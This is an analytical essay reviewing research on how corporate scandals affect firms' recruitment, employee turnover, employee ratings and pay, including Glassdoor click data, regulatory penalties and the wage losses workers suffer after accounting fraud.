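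In Brekke and Nyborg's model in *Attracting responsible employees*, people with strong moral motivation shirk less and choose to work for responsible firms, which leaves irresponsible firms with recruits who make less effort. If productivity depends enough on effort that employers can't observe, every irresponsible firm can go out of business, even when many workers have no moral motivation. The survival of the tobacco industry suggests that this extreme result is uncommon. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* reports some support for the milder claim that responsible employers can pay less and still attract more motivated and cooperative staff. It cautions that the research is at an early stage and that this advantage doesn't necessarily make such firms more profitable.

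Hirschman himself thought voice works better when people can credibly threaten to leave. In the firm of 100, suppose replacing each objector costs 100,000 and the misconduct is worth 1.5 million. If all 20 objectors threaten to leave unless it stops, the firm stands to lose 2 million, and the managers do better to stop. If ten have already resigned, the other ten can threaten a loss of only 1 million, and the managers do better to carry on. The first ten resignations also cost the firm 1 million, but reforming would not recover that money.

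Objectors therefore have most influence before they leave, although managers will stop believing a threat to quit if nobody ever carries it out. Hirschman argued that loyalty can help by keeping people long enough to try persuasion first. During the Vietnam War, he also criticised American officials who opposed the policy but did not resign, and who could excuse staying by telling themselves that things would be worse without them. An objector who stays but keeps quiet does no more to persuade managers than one who has left.

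People who leave can still put pressure on the firm from outside. A former actuary can explain the insurer's files to a regulator without fearing dismissal, which makes exposure more likely, though confidentiality agreements may limit what she can say and her knowledge will go out of date. A group of leavers might also start a rival insurer, giving the remaining objectors the clean alternative they lacked. That would make their threats to leave more credible, but if they did leave, the old firm would lose the rest of its critics.

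### Evidence that would decide between them

Higher pay after a scandal is consistent with firms either absorbing the cost and carrying on or being deterred by it. If they absorb it, they should stop only when the misconduct itself becomes less profitable. If it deters them, firms that depend on scarce staff should stop sooner than other firms facing the same fines and loss of customers.

Hirschman's argument is harder to test, because internal complaints fall both when conduct improves and when the people who complain have left. A researcher would have to compare complaints with something the staff don't control, such as the share of the insurer's refusals that an independent ombudsman overturns. If complaints fell but that share did not, the insurer would probably have lost its critics, whereas if both fell, its conduct would probably have improved. The researcher could also check whether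 managers act on a larger share of complaints when rival firms are hiring nearby. If they do, the possibility that staff will leave is making their complaints more effective.

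## Do job seekers stay away, and for how long?

After a scandal, job seekers can avoid a firm more easily than employees can leave it, because a job seeker only has to skip its advertisement. So if a scandal drives anyone away, it should drive away job seekers.

The most direct evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where people look for jobs, rate employers and report their pay. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* uses the site's records of individual searches from mid-2016 to January 2019. The researchers took scandals from annual lists of business misdeeds in *Fortune* and similar publications. After dropping small firms, accounting frauds and product recalls, they had eleven scandals, but search records for only five.

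| Employer and scandal | News broke | Comparison firms | Clicks on comparison firms | Same person also clicked on the scandal firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, account fraud | September 2016 | Bank of America, Citi, J.P. Morgan | 65,186 | 1,608 (2.5%) |
| Uber, sexual harassment | February 2017 | Airbnb, Lyft, Twitter | 31,378 | 3,379 (10.8%) |
| United Airlines, customer abuse | April 2017 | American Airlines, Delta | 13,059 | 119 (0.9%) |
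| Equifax, data breach | September 2017 | ADP, First Data, TransUnion | 22,729 | 173 (0.8%) |
| Facebook, data misuse | March 2018 | Amazon, Google | 348,302 | 14,491 (4.2%) |

The researchers chose comparison firms in similar industries that advertised jobs in similar places. Each week, they checked whether people who clicked on a comparison firm's advertisement also clicked on the scandal firm's advertisement for the same occupation. Someone who looks at an engineering job at Lyft, for example, would presumably be interested in one at Uber. If fewer of these people look at Uber after its scandal, the cause is unlikely to be a general slump in job hunting, because the count excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

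### Four months of fewer clicks

In the four weeks before the news broke, 3.9% of users who clicked on a comparison firm also clicked on the scandal firm, and 1% started an application there. The table shows how those rates changed, in percentage points, for all users and for users with a master's degree, a doctorate or a professional degree in business, law or medicine.

| Weeks after the news | Clicks, all users | Applications, all users | Clicks, advanced degree | Applications, advanced degree |
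|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the scandal | 3.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 0–3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4–7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| 8–11 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 12–15 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 16–19 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 20–23 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The drop was largest in the second month, when clicks were down by about 15% and applications by about 30%. People who still looked at the firm's jobs were therefore less likely to apply. Roughly 21 clicks in 100 led to an application that month, down from roughly 26 before the news. Clicks may understate the reaction, since people who have just read about a scandal might open the firm's job ads out of curiosity.

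It isn't clear why the second month is worse than the first, but job seekers may respond to reviews as well as headlines. Employees rate these firms lower after a scandal, and Glassdoor shows the newest reviews first, so a job seeker in week six would see more complaints than one in week one.

After 16 weeks the fall in clicks had disappeared. Applications took a little longer to recover, especially among people with advanced degrees. Job seekers may have forgotten the scandal, but the firms may also have made their jobs more attractive. The same paper finds that firms paid more in the years after a scandal, so applicants may have come back for the higher pay without forgiving the firm.

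A firm in trouble may also advertise fewer jobs, which would reduce clicks even if nobody minded the scandal. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using only occupations where the scandal firm still had a vacancy. The fall was slightly larger, at 0.5 percentage points in the first month and 0.7 in the second, from a base of 4.3%. This check accounts for a firm that stops hiring programmers altogether, but not for one that cuts its advertisements for programmers from fifty to ten.

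Different people may also have been looking for work before and after the news. Among users who clicked on the same comparison firm in both periods, the share who also clicked on the scandal firm fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. Their application rate fell too, from 2.1% to 1.7%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

### How much rests on Uber

The researchers weighted the five employers equally so that Facebook, with nearly three-quarters of the clicks, would not dominate the result. As a result, the 119 clicks on United Airlines, fewer than four a week, count as much as the 14,491 on Facebook.

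Equal weighting also gives Uber a large influence on the average, because its click rate was much higher than the others'. If Uber's rate had dropped from 11% to 8% and nothing had changed at the other four firms, the average would have fallen by 0.6 percentage points, which is the entire measured effect at its peak. If everyone had stopped clicking on Equifax and United, the average would have fallen by only about 0.3 points. The paper reports only the average, so we can't tell whether job seekers avoided all five firms or mainly one.

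The estimates are also probably less precise than they look. The paper adjusts its standard errors (a measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance) for ratings and pay, because reports about the same employer tend to move together, but it mentions no such adjustment for clicks. There are 480,654 observations but only five scandals, and a hiring drive at Lyft around the time of a scandal could affect thousands of observations at once.

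The finding is still plausible, because click rates were steady in the two months before the news and fell in the month it broke. But the true effect at a sixth firm could easily be half or twice as large as the estimate.

### Why people with advanced degrees react more

The click rate of people with advanced degrees fell by 1.3 points in the second month, or 27% of its usual level. They accounted for 29% of the observations, so the fall among everyone else must have been about 0.3 points. The difference was weaker for applications. The drop was larger in points for people with advanced degrees, but it was about a third of their usual rate, a similar proportion to that for all users.

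The paper's most dramatic number probably overstates job seekers' reaction. Among people with advanced degrees who went on to apply to a comparison firm, the click rate for the scandal firm fell by 3.1 points in the second month, from 6.9% in the four weeks before the news. But the rate was 1.4 points lower in the four weeks before that, and measured against that earlier period, the fall is 1.7 points. Some of the fall was probably a return to normal after an unusually good month.

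Educated job seekers seem to be choosier about employers in general, perhaps because they have better outside options, so their stronger reaction to misconduct may not mean that they object to it more. They avoid firms that might collapse as well as ones that have behaved badly. Brown and Matsa studied distressed banks and other financial firms, which hadn't necessarily done anything wrong, and also found the largest effects in jobs that required a college education.

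Fear for the firm's future may also explain part of the Glassdoor result, but probably not all of it. Employees' ratings of career opportunities at the scandal-hit firms barely moved, and they would probably have fallen if employees thought the business was in danger. Job seekers know less than employees, though, and may have worried more.

Brown and Matsa also measured the quality of applicants, which the Glassdoor paper could not. A firm with 100 applicants for three posts can lose 30 of them and still hire the same three people, provided the strongest candidates are not among the 30. A degree is only a rough guide to who the strongest candidates are.

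In the Brazilian job-advertisement experiment, Rauter reports, a good ESG record also appealed more to people who were white or described themselves as politically liberal or moderate. Preferences for most other benefits, such as pensions and medical cover, hardly differed between groups. A scandal with a political side may therefore deter some applicants but not others. A good record attracted about 60% as much interest as the chance to work from home. If a bad record deters applicants about as much as a good one attracts them, a firm could perhaps win many of them back by letting them work from home.

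### Making excuses for a desirable employer

Job seekers also have a motive to play down a scandal when they badly want the job. Antonetti, Crisafulli and Tuncdogan (2020), in *Just Look the Other Way*, tested this on 299 Americans looking for work. Participants read about three invented sports retailers at a job fair and later rated one of them as a place to work, from 1 to 7. For half the participants, that retailer dominated its market, with more staff, higher sales and more business abroad. Some participants also read a news story about pollution in the supply chains of all three retailers.

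The pollution lowered the average rating from 4.84 to 4.26. An ordinary retailer's rating dropped from 4.92 to 4.02, whereas a dominant one's dropped only from 4.77 to 4.50. The difference between the two drops narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The leniency was greatest among people keen to work in sports retailing. The researchers suggest that such people excuse the employer because its guilt would reflect on them once they joined. On this account, the fear of stigma that keeps some people away leads others to decide that the firm did nothing very bad.

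A second experiment, with 506 job seekers, supports this less clearly. Participants rated one retailer, and the pollution came from a factory that made its clothes. The retailer's attractiveness fell from 4.68 to about 3.3 or 3.4, and whether it was dominant made no clear difference. When the pollution involved the retailer's most important brand, however, participants judged a dominant retailer's ethics less harshly than an ordinary one's (2.89 against 2.24). They did not do so when it involved a minor brand. Antonetti and colleagues argue that people who are sure of their good opinion of a company resist bad news most when it threatens what they admire.

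Attractiveness fell by about 0.6 points in the experiment where all three retailers were guilty and by about 1.3 in the one where participants read about only one retailer. This fits the premise that workers punish misconduct when they have a cleaner employer to turn to, although the two pollution stories also differed in other ways. Participants only rated the retailers, and nobody turned down a real job. Even the ordinary retailer in the first experiment scored just above the middle of the scale, so many of the people who thought less of it might have taken the job anyway.

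### Offers turned down at Facebook

Press reports about Facebook describe a far larger reaction, and at a later stage of hiring. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Fourteen months later, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that candidates had become much less likely to accept Facebook's job offers, according to more than half a dozen recruiters who had recently left the company (*Facebook has struggled to hire talent since the Cambridge Analytica scandal*, 2019).

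TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year (Report)* repeats CNBC's figures. Among graduates of leading universities, the share who accepted full-time job offers from Facebook had fallen from 85% to between 35% and 55%, and was lowest at Carnegie Mellon. Among software engineers, it had fallen from 90% in late 2016 to about 50% in early 2019.

Facebook said the numbers were "totally wrong". It pointed to its high places in employer rankings by Indeed, LinkedIn and Glassdoor, and said it still saw strong acceptance rates at universities. But Price noted in *Facebook is reportedly having a tough time recruiting* that the company did not specify what was inaccurate, and it gave no figures of its own in the statement that TheWrap printed.

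Former recruiters are well placed to know acceptance rates, but they may have grievances or mainly remember the worst cases. The figure for engineers starts more than a year before the Cambridge Analytica story, so some of the fall may have happened before the story broke. Rival employers may also have improved their offers over those two years.

TheWrap also reports that Facebook was adding employees at a record pace at the end of 2018. The recruiters could still be right that fewer candidates were accepting offers, because a rich company can make more offers and keep growing. To hire 100 graduates, a company needs about 118 offers if 85% accept and about 222 if 45% do. The extra offers take more of the recruiters' time and perhaps mean a lower bar for the last hundred. One recruiter told CNBC that recruiters could usually rely on the brand for half the work of persuading a candidate, and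 that many colleagues now had to work hard at it for the first time.

If the recruiters were even roughly right, the effect at Facebook was larger and lasted longer than the Glassdoor clicks would suggest. Carnegie Mellon graduates with several offers are unusual job seekers, and they may have lost very little by turning Facebook down. Facebook also had a year of further privacy scandals, each of which could have restarted the four-month period.

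### When the vacancy stays open

Offers and clicks matter to a firm mainly because they affect how quickly and how well it fills its jobs. In *When Disaster Strikes*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with American job advertisements, though they studied climate disasters rather than scandals. They reasoned that people who had just lived through a flood or wildfire would care more about an employer's environmental record, even if that record hadn't changed.

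Compared with firms with good environmental records, firms with poor ones took 1.3% longer to fill vacancies in counties hit by a disaster in the previous six months than they did elsewhere. That is less than a day for a job that normally takes 60 days to fill. Huang and colleagues found similar results in neighbouring counties that had escaped most of the destruction, so storm damage to the firms themselves doesn't seem to explain the delay. The delay was longer where more people believed in climate change. The firms with poor records also hired people with less education and experience, according to HKUST IEMS's *When Disaster Strikes*, a summary of the research.

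A disaster only reminds people of something they could have known already, so a scandal that reveals new facts should have a stronger effect. Still, the study shows how, when job seekers lose some interest in a firm, it can fill its jobs with slightly worse recruits rather than leave them vacant, and managers may not notice the difference in quality.

The Glassdoor figures suggest that a firm loses roughly 7% of a year's applications after a single scandal, and roughly 10% of those from people with advanced degrees, if it recruits evenly through the year and the effect ends after 23 weeks. That would make little difference to an employer with 40 applicants for every post. The loss could be much more serious for a firm that competes for a few dozen people who all have other offers, but the best evidence on such firms is still the disputed recollections of Facebook's recruiters.

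## Do employees leave, and where do they go?

One would expect current employees to react less strongly to a scandal than job seekers. *Seeking Greener Pastures*, a paper by DesJardine and Briscoe in the *Academy of Management Journal*, measured employees' reactions by matching LinkedIn career histories from 735 large American firms between 2013 and 2020 to regulatory penalties for acts that harmed people other than shareholders. Penalties worth 5% of a year's revenue were associated with "a 3.93 percent increase in employee turnover", according to the paper as quoted by the Tuck School of Business.

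### Six more leavers in a thousand

A rise of 3.93% could be relative, so that a firm that normally loses 100 people a year would lose about 104. It could also be in percentage points, which would be a far larger effect. The table shows both readings for three assumed rates of normal turnover.

| Leavers per 1,000 staff in a normal year | After the penalty, if the rise is relative | After the penalty, if it is in percentage points |
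|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 139 |
| 150 | 156 | 189 |
| 200 | 208 | 239 |

The relative reading is almost certainly right. DesJardine and Briscoe put the cost of replacing the extra leavers at up to $10 million for a representative firm. If replacing someone costs a year's salary and the average salary is $80,000, that would cover 125 people. With normal turnover of 15%, the relative reading implies a firm of about 21,000 employees, a believable size for a large American company, while the percentage-point reading implies about 3,200, which is rather small for this sample. *To Greener Pastures They Go?*, Briscoe's summary of an earlier version of the paper, also reports "a 4.7% increase in employee departures", which is hard to read as percentage points.

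A penalty of 5% of revenue seems to add about six leavers per thousand staff. That is not a huge number, although Tuck School of Business says that "huge numbers" of employees left Abbott Laboratories, Goldman Sachs and Occidental Petroleum after their fines. Most fines are also much smaller than 5% of revenue. The $1.6 billion that Abbott paid for illegally marketing a drug would reach that level only at a company with revenue of $32 billion or less. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a fine of 0.5% of revenue would add fewer than one leaver per thousand.

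The average could still hide a large loss from one group. If all six came from a research group of 50, that group would lose an extra 12% of its members in a year. But DesJardine and Briscoe found the effect throughout the hierarchy, so it probably isn't concentrated among a few senior people. The estimate may also be too low, because regulators often impose a penalty long after the press has reported the misconduct, and some employees will have left by then.

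### Did they jump?

DesJardine and Briscoe describe these departures as voluntary. A LinkedIn profile usually shows when someone left a job and where they went next, but rarely whether they were forced out. A fine worth 5% of revenue could easily lead to job cuts. Precise dates for the violations and the job moves make it easier to rule out a decline that began years earlier, but they don't rule out job cuts caused by the fine.

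The best evidence that layoffs don't fully explain the turnover is that it rose more when violations were out of keeping with the firm's history. A $100 million fine takes the same cash from a firm with a clean record as from one that is fined every year, so if more people leave the firm with the clean record, the lost money can't be the whole reason. This pattern fits Briscoe's theory that a violation makes employees revise their view of their employer, since staff at a firm that is fined every year learn little from the next fine. Turnover also rose more when violations were broad or rapid, but this is weaker evidence because such violations are more likely to bring reorganisations and new management.

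A better check would be to drop the firms that gave notice of large layoffs, as American employers generally must, and see whether the effect remains. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting*, a related paper on accounting failures, says that neither labour demand nor falling share prices explain its results on employees' responses.

The other main evidence is that leavers tend to join cleaner firms in the same industry, which DesJardine and Briscoe call "purposeful sorting rather than random mobility". But some of this would happen by chance. Suppose Ines's industry has ten insurers of equal size, and regulators have recently fined three of them, including hers. If she chose her next employer at random from the other nine, she would join a clean firm seven times in nine. Clean firms may also be hiring more, since they have no fine to pay. The share of leavers who join clean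 firms should therefore be compared with those firms' share of all the jobs her employer's rivals are filling. Only the excess is evidence that leavers chose a clean record on purpose.

Even if the leavers deliberately chose firms without violations, their motive is unclear. The Tuck School of Business suggests that they wanted to escape stigma, but someone who only wanted a secure job might make the same move, because a firm without violations is less likely to face a large fine next year. The leavers' destinations are evidence against one kind of layoff explanation, in which a whole industry is shrinking and people take whatever jobs they can get.

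Workers don't always prefer a more honest employer, either. *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover* found that staff at vehicle emissions testing firms, where many customers want their car to pass whether or not it should, stayed longer if the firm cheated. The paper suggests that cheating kept the firms financially healthy, which meant better pay and more stable jobs. It also suggests that employees found it rewarding to do customers a favour. Employees may therefore tolerate misconduct, or even like it, while it benefits the people they deal with and nobody punishes it.

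### What happens to those who stay

At a firm with normal turnover of 15%, about 840 of every 1,000 employees would still be there a year after a severe penalty. They may work less willingly or warn others away, but turnover figures don't measure either response.

Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, studied Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2016 at firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued over their accounts. They compared ratings before and after the SEC made each case public, using other firms to account for general trends. The overall company rating, from one to five stars, fell by 0.32 standard deviations. That is about 0.4 stars if a standard deviation is about 1.3 stars, a reasonable guess for such a scale. The share of reviewers who would recommend the firm fell by 14 percentage points, from roughly 60%.

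| What employees rated | Fall after the announcement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Career opportunities | 0.40 |
| Pay and benefits | 0.37 |
| Senior leadership | 0.35 |
| Work-life balance | 0.29 |
| Culture and values | 0.26 |

The size of the fall in the overall rating depends on which reviews are counted. Zhou and Makridis kept only reviews from people who had given their age, education, length of service and other details, which left fewer than 4% of the 3.7 million reviews. When they included reviews from people who had left out some of these details, the fall shrank to 0.13 standard deviations, or less than 0.2 stars.

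Zhou and Makridis argue that a damaged reputation explains most of the fall in ratings. Ratings did not rise and fall with the firm's share price. Less serious accounting misstatements, which analysts noticed but the public mostly didn't, had no clear effect on ratings, even in years when the firm's shares did badly. They also point out that legal costs should hurt most at the start, but the overall rating fell by 0.21 in the year of the announcement and by an average of 0.32 when all later years are included. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.2, though, so the difference could easily be chance.

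The table complicates their argument, because employees' ratings of the firm fell most for careers and pay and least for culture. If disgust at the fraud were the main reason, culture ratings would probably have fallen more. Employees seem more likely to have been worried about their own prospects, and they had reason to worry, since Zhou and Makridis cite research showing that firms shed workers once investigators detect misreporting.

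*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* found that after scandals such as harassment, employees also gave their firm lower ratings and were less willing to recommend it, but their view of career opportunities hardly changed. Unlike accounting fraud, such scandals don't necessarily reveal anything about the business itself. A fall in the overall rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts fell.

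In April 2014, national news reported that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had been falsifying waiting times. Patients had waited 115 days on average, against a target of 14. *The Effects of Organizational Scandals on the Desirability of Public Organizations* (Lee, Abner and Hameduddin, 2024) uses the government's yearly staff survey from 2011 to 2017 to compare the department with two others, Agriculture and Justice. After the scandal, job satisfaction at Veterans Affairs fell relative to the other two, and so did the share of staff who would recommend it as a place to work. Fear for the employer's finances can't explain these relative declines at a government department.

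The department was in no danger of going bankrupt, and Congress responded to the scandal by approving another $16 billion for veterans' health. But staff may still have feared for their jobs. Congress also made it easier to dismiss hospital administrators and senior executives, and in a Gallup poll on how to fix the department, Americans' second most common answer was to fire everybody in it. This was also only one scandal at one employer, and other changes there after 2014 could have affected morale too.

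### Punishing the firm or helping its victims

Employees unhappy with what their employer did might try to make up for it, or they might retaliate against the employer. Hericher and Bridoux, in *Employees' Emotional and Behavioral Reactions to Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, tested both possibilities with 486 British workers, who imagined working for a maker of Covid vaccines. In the story, a machine breakdown had cut production. Depending on the version, the company either kept sharing its vaccines between rich and poor countries as agreed or sold them all to rich countries.

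Participants then received a real bonus of 50 pence, which they could keep or donate. Half could give to Human Rights Watch, which the researchers described as a group that exposes companies' misbehaviour. The other half could give to the Red Cross, which was raising money for vaccines in poorer countries. In the Human Rights Watch group, people whose imaginary employer had abandoned the poor countries gave about 50% more than people whose employer had kept to the agreement. In the Red Cross group, they gave only about 10% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

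Wrongdoing seems to have made people more eager to punish the company, but not much more generous to its victims. However, donations to the Red Cross had less room to rise, because people gave it a lot even when the company had behaved well. Also, nobody was punishing their own employer, and the sums were tiny.

In another experiment, Hericher and Bridoux asked 241 British workers to recall either a time their real employer had knowingly and wrongly harmed customers or an ordinary piece of business. Those who recalled harm reported speaking ill of the firm much more (4.10 against 2.67 on the researchers' scale) but were no more inclined to help the customers (4.92 against 4.89). In both experiments, anger partly explained why people punished the firm. Sympathy made people more willing to help the victims and also more willing to punish, which the researchers had not expected. People also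 felt guiltier about misconduct, but their guilt did not clearly lead them to make amends.

A firm may not be able to keep a scandal quiet by retaining its staff. Employees who stay and complain to friends or on Glassdoor may put off applicants who had already forgotten the headlines. These complaints count as voice in Hirschman's sense only if they also reach someone who can change the conduct.

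### Who reacts most?

The evidence conflicts on whether highly educated people react more strongly than others. Job seekers with advanced degrees turned away from scandal-hit firms more than other job seekers did. But among the employees in Zhou and Makridis's data, people without a degree lowered their overall rating of their employer by 0.91 standard deviations after the announcement, while graduates lowered theirs by 0.22. The University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* reports that better-paid executives were more likely to leave after a blow to their company's reputation, which is closer to the result for job seekers. The researcher, Andrus, thought this was because they find new jobs more easily.

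| Source | Misconduct | What people did | Who reacted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* | Scandals other than accounting fraud | Clicked less on job advertisements | People with advanced degrees |
| University of Missouri | Any blow to reputation | Left (executives only) | The better paid |
| Tuck School of Business | Violations that regulators penalised | Left | Staff at all levels |
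| Zhou and Makridis | Accounting misconduct | Gave lower ratings | People without a degree |

Departures are unlikely to explain the gap of about 0.9 stars between graduates' and non-graduates' ratings. If the angriest graduates left while people with fewer outside options stayed and complained, graduates' ratings would look better than they should, but the effect would be small. DesJardine and Briscoe found six extra leavers per thousand. Even if all six were graduates who would have given the firm one star instead of an average 3.3, their absence would raise the average among a thousand graduates by little more than 0.01 stars. Turnover may be higher after an accounting fraud than after a fine, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the gap. Outside options could still matter if people who know they can leave feel less trapped and so less bitter.

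A second possibility is that graduates had already lowered their ratings before the news came out, so they had less reason to lower them again when the SEC confirmed their suspicions. Zhou and Makridis found that employees' overall rating was 0.20 standard deviations lower in the years when the firm was committing the misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older staff and people working in the same state as the headquarters, who are more likely to hold senior posts and know what is going on. Graduates' ratings fell by 0.36 in those years and the ratings of people without degrees showed no clear change, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

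This is plausible, but the figures behind it are shaky. Ratings in the headquarters state supposedly fell by 1.89 standard deviations during the misconduct. A standard deviation is 1.3 stars, so that would take an average firm from 3.3 stars to 0.8, below the lowest rating Glassdoor allows. The figure is most likely so extreme because it comes from only a handful of firms. When Zhou and Makridis tried to predict misconduct from ratings, they had only 13 quarters in which a firm was misbehaving. Adding ratings to the usual financial warning signs raised the number they caught from 8 to 11, but also raised false alarms from 891 to 954.

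I expect money to be the main explanation, because accounting fraud seems to have reduced pay more for less-educated workers. Their pay fell by about 11% in the two years after an announcement. Pay also fell for newer staff, younger staff and those outside the headquarters state, but Zhou and Makridis found no lasting effect on pay overall. A warehouse worker who earns less after the fraud comes to light has a good reason to give the firm a low rating, even if the fraud itself doesn't bother her. If a scandal leaves the business intact, she might not have that reason, and the people who react most might be those who can be choosy about where they work.

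Ratings from employees with less than a year at the firm fell by 1.57 standard deviations after the announcement, against 0.31 for everyone else. The estimate covers all the years after the announcement, and any of these newer employees who wrote more than a year after it had joined when the misconduct was already public, so they were not reacting to a shock. They may have had few other offers, or the firm may have been giving newcomers worse jobs, but in either case it had not simply replaced its critics with contented people.

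Chance could also explain much of the gap between people with and without degrees. The margin of error on the fall for people without degrees runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 standard deviations, so their true fall could be smaller than the estimate for graduates.

Researchers would need to follow the same employees through both kinds of scandal, with records of their pay, ratings and reasons for leaving, to choose between these explanations. If lost pay is the cause, less-educated workers whose pay held up should react no more than graduates do. If graduates learn of scandals earlier, their ratings should start to fall before the news breaks, and at many more firms than Zhou and Makridis could observe. If the cause is outside options, graduates should leave more often when rival firms are hiring and complain more when those firms are not.

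## Who bears the cost: the firm or its workers?

If a scandal makes a firm a less attractive employer, the firm should have to pay its staff more, and the workers should gain what the firm loses. Research on pay partly supports this for scandals that hurt only a firm's reputation. After accounting fraud, however, employees lose money, probably far more than most firms spend on retaining them.

### A small premium at ten companies

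*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market*, a working paper from April 2019, uses about two million salaries that people reported to Glassdoor from 2008 onwards. Some came from staff at ten companies that had a scandal, such as bribery at GlaxoSmithKline or price gouging at the drug maker Mylan. The paper uses a difference-in-differences regression to estimate how pay changed at a firm after its scandal. The regression controls for each worker's occupation, state, education, gender and experience, for yearly changes in what each occupation earns, and for how well each employer normally pays.

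Pay rose after a scandal by an average of 1.4% or 2.7%, depending on how the researchers weighted the companies. The lower figure weights every salary report equally, so it mostly reflects Wells Fargo and Macy's, which account for 81% of the 8,804 post-scandal reports. The higher figure weights each company equally in each year, so Volkswagen's 41 reports from the first calendar year after its scandal count as much as Wells Fargo's 2,065. Both estimates pass only a loose test of statistical significance, and the margin of error on the higher one runs from just below zero to about 5.6%.

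Different people reported their salaries before and after each scandal, which is another reason for caution. If a company's better-paid analysts are more likely to stay, average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. The estimates also cover only base pay. A firm whose share price has fallen might raise salaries to offset the lost value of share awards, and the regression would show a premium even if total pay had dropped.

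About 950,000 of the reports included the worker's education. The table shows the approximate change in pay for each group. The average for all staff is based on the full set of reports.

| Education | First calendar year after the scandal | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | −3% | −7% |
| Bachelor's degree | +2% | +3% |
| Advanced degree | +14% | +12% |
| All staff | +4% | +2% |

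The average premium seems to fade, and the figure for later years could easily be due to chance. The premium for advanced degrees hardly fades. The researchers suggest that salaries are slow to come down once a firm has raised them.

The 12% to 14% figure is less certain than it looks. The statistical test was of the 17- or 18-point gap between people with advanced degrees and people without a degree, which is unlikely to be chance. But part of that gap comes from the apparent fall in pay for people without a degree, which could well be chance. Sony and Volkswagen also each had 50 or fewer salary reports in the first year, and only some of those can have come from people with advanced degrees.

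If pay at the bottom really fell, the firms covered part of the premium by holding down their other staff's pay. The researchers raise this possibility because employees rated their pay no higher after a scandal, and slightly lower four to six months later.

Even 2.7% is small next to the premium of roughly 7% to 15% that Schneider and colleagues found in Swiss industries seen as immoral, or the similar pay gap between responsible and other firms in Sweden. That difference is unsurprising, because a tobacco company's reputation changes little from year to year, whereas job seekers seemed to return to the scandal-hit firms on Glassdoor after about four months.

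### Following the people instead of the firm

Glassdoor's salary data show what a company pays its workers, but not what happens to those who leave. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2019) follows individual workers by linking US Census Bureau wage records to SEC actions against firms for serious misreporting. The 2019 draft covers 414,000 workers and about 200 frauds. *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (Walsh, 2021), a summary from Stanford's business school, gives the sample as 362,000 people at about 150 firms between 1989 and 2008.

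Choi and Gipper paired each fraud firm with another in the same industry that had similar size, profits, debt and staff growth just before the fraud began. They compared the earnings of people who already worked at the two firms at that point, through up to three years of fraud and six years afterwards. The earnings records cover people who moved to other employers, and generally include bonuses and shares as well as salaries.

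In the study's strictest comparison, which allows for shocks to each industry in each county, employees of fraud firms earned about 9% less a year over the whole period. The result held after matching firms on sales growth during the fraud, excluding invented revenue. When the study also matched individual employees by age, education, experience, gender and earlier pay, the average loss fell to about 3.7%, and most of the yearly estimates could have been due to chance. However, that test discarded 71% of the observations, and the fraud firms' staff had been earning more than their matches just before the fraud, so it probably understates the loss. The study also excludes anyone without a recorded wage, so it misses much of the earnings lost to long unemployment.

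### Half of one year's pay

Choi and Gipper (2024), in the published version under the same title, put the loss at "about 50% of cumulative annual wages". Walsh describes it as half of what employees would have earned over the following decade. Someone earning $60,000 a year would lose $300,000 by Walsh's description, but $30,000 if the figure means half of one year's wages.

The 50% loss is almost certainly half of one year's pay, not half of a decade's earnings. Over nine years, losing 3.7% a year adds up to 33% of one year's pay, and losing 9% a year adds up to 81%, so a total of 50% falls between the two. To lose half of a decade's earnings, people would have to lose half their pay every year, and no loss in the 2019 draft is close to that large. Even at firms that went bankrupt, staff who were still earning made 17% to 27% less in the years after the fraud.

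Walsh compares the 50% with losses from Chinese competition and from the Clean Air Act, an American pollution law, and these comparisons suggest the same conclusion.

 

*Trade Adjustment*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, found that Chinese import competition cost a worker in a heavily exposed industry a total of 46% of one year's income over 16 years, compared with a worker in a lightly exposed one. Choi and Gipper's draft describes this as a cumulative loss of "46% of their earnings", so they evidently use such phrases for losses counted in years of pay. After the Clean Air Act rules changed, earnings fell by a little over 5% in three years and began to recover after about five, for a total loss of 20% of earlier earnings, according to a summary by the labour economics institute IZA. These figures are consistent only if the 20% is also a share of one year's pay.

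Half a year's pay is still a serious loss. It is about what workers lose to Chinese competition and somewhat less than they lose in an ordinary bankruptcy. In *Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy*, Graham, Kim and colleagues estimate the bankruptcy loss at 67% of a year's pay over seven years.

### Hired for show, then laid off

In the first year of the fraud, fraudulent firms' workforces grew by 19%, about 9 points more than those of the comparison firms. Choi and Gipper suggest that executives hire to make the business look healthy. But wages reduce reported profit immediately, so the executives have a reason to hire cheaply. Long-serving employees left at a higher rate that year, which suggests that the firms were replacing expensive staff with a larger number of cheaper ones.

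When the fraud ends, the firm no longer needs the extra workers. Headcount fell by 3% to 5% a year for several years, and this decline accounts for most of the wage loss. Laid-off workers lose the value of skills that were useful mainly to their old employer, and they compete for jobs with hundreds of former colleagues who have the same experience. WorldCom, a telecommunications company that admitted a $4 billion accounting fraud in June 2002, cut 17,000 jobs in one day. It was based in Clinton, Mississippi, where few other telecommunications firms could hire people.

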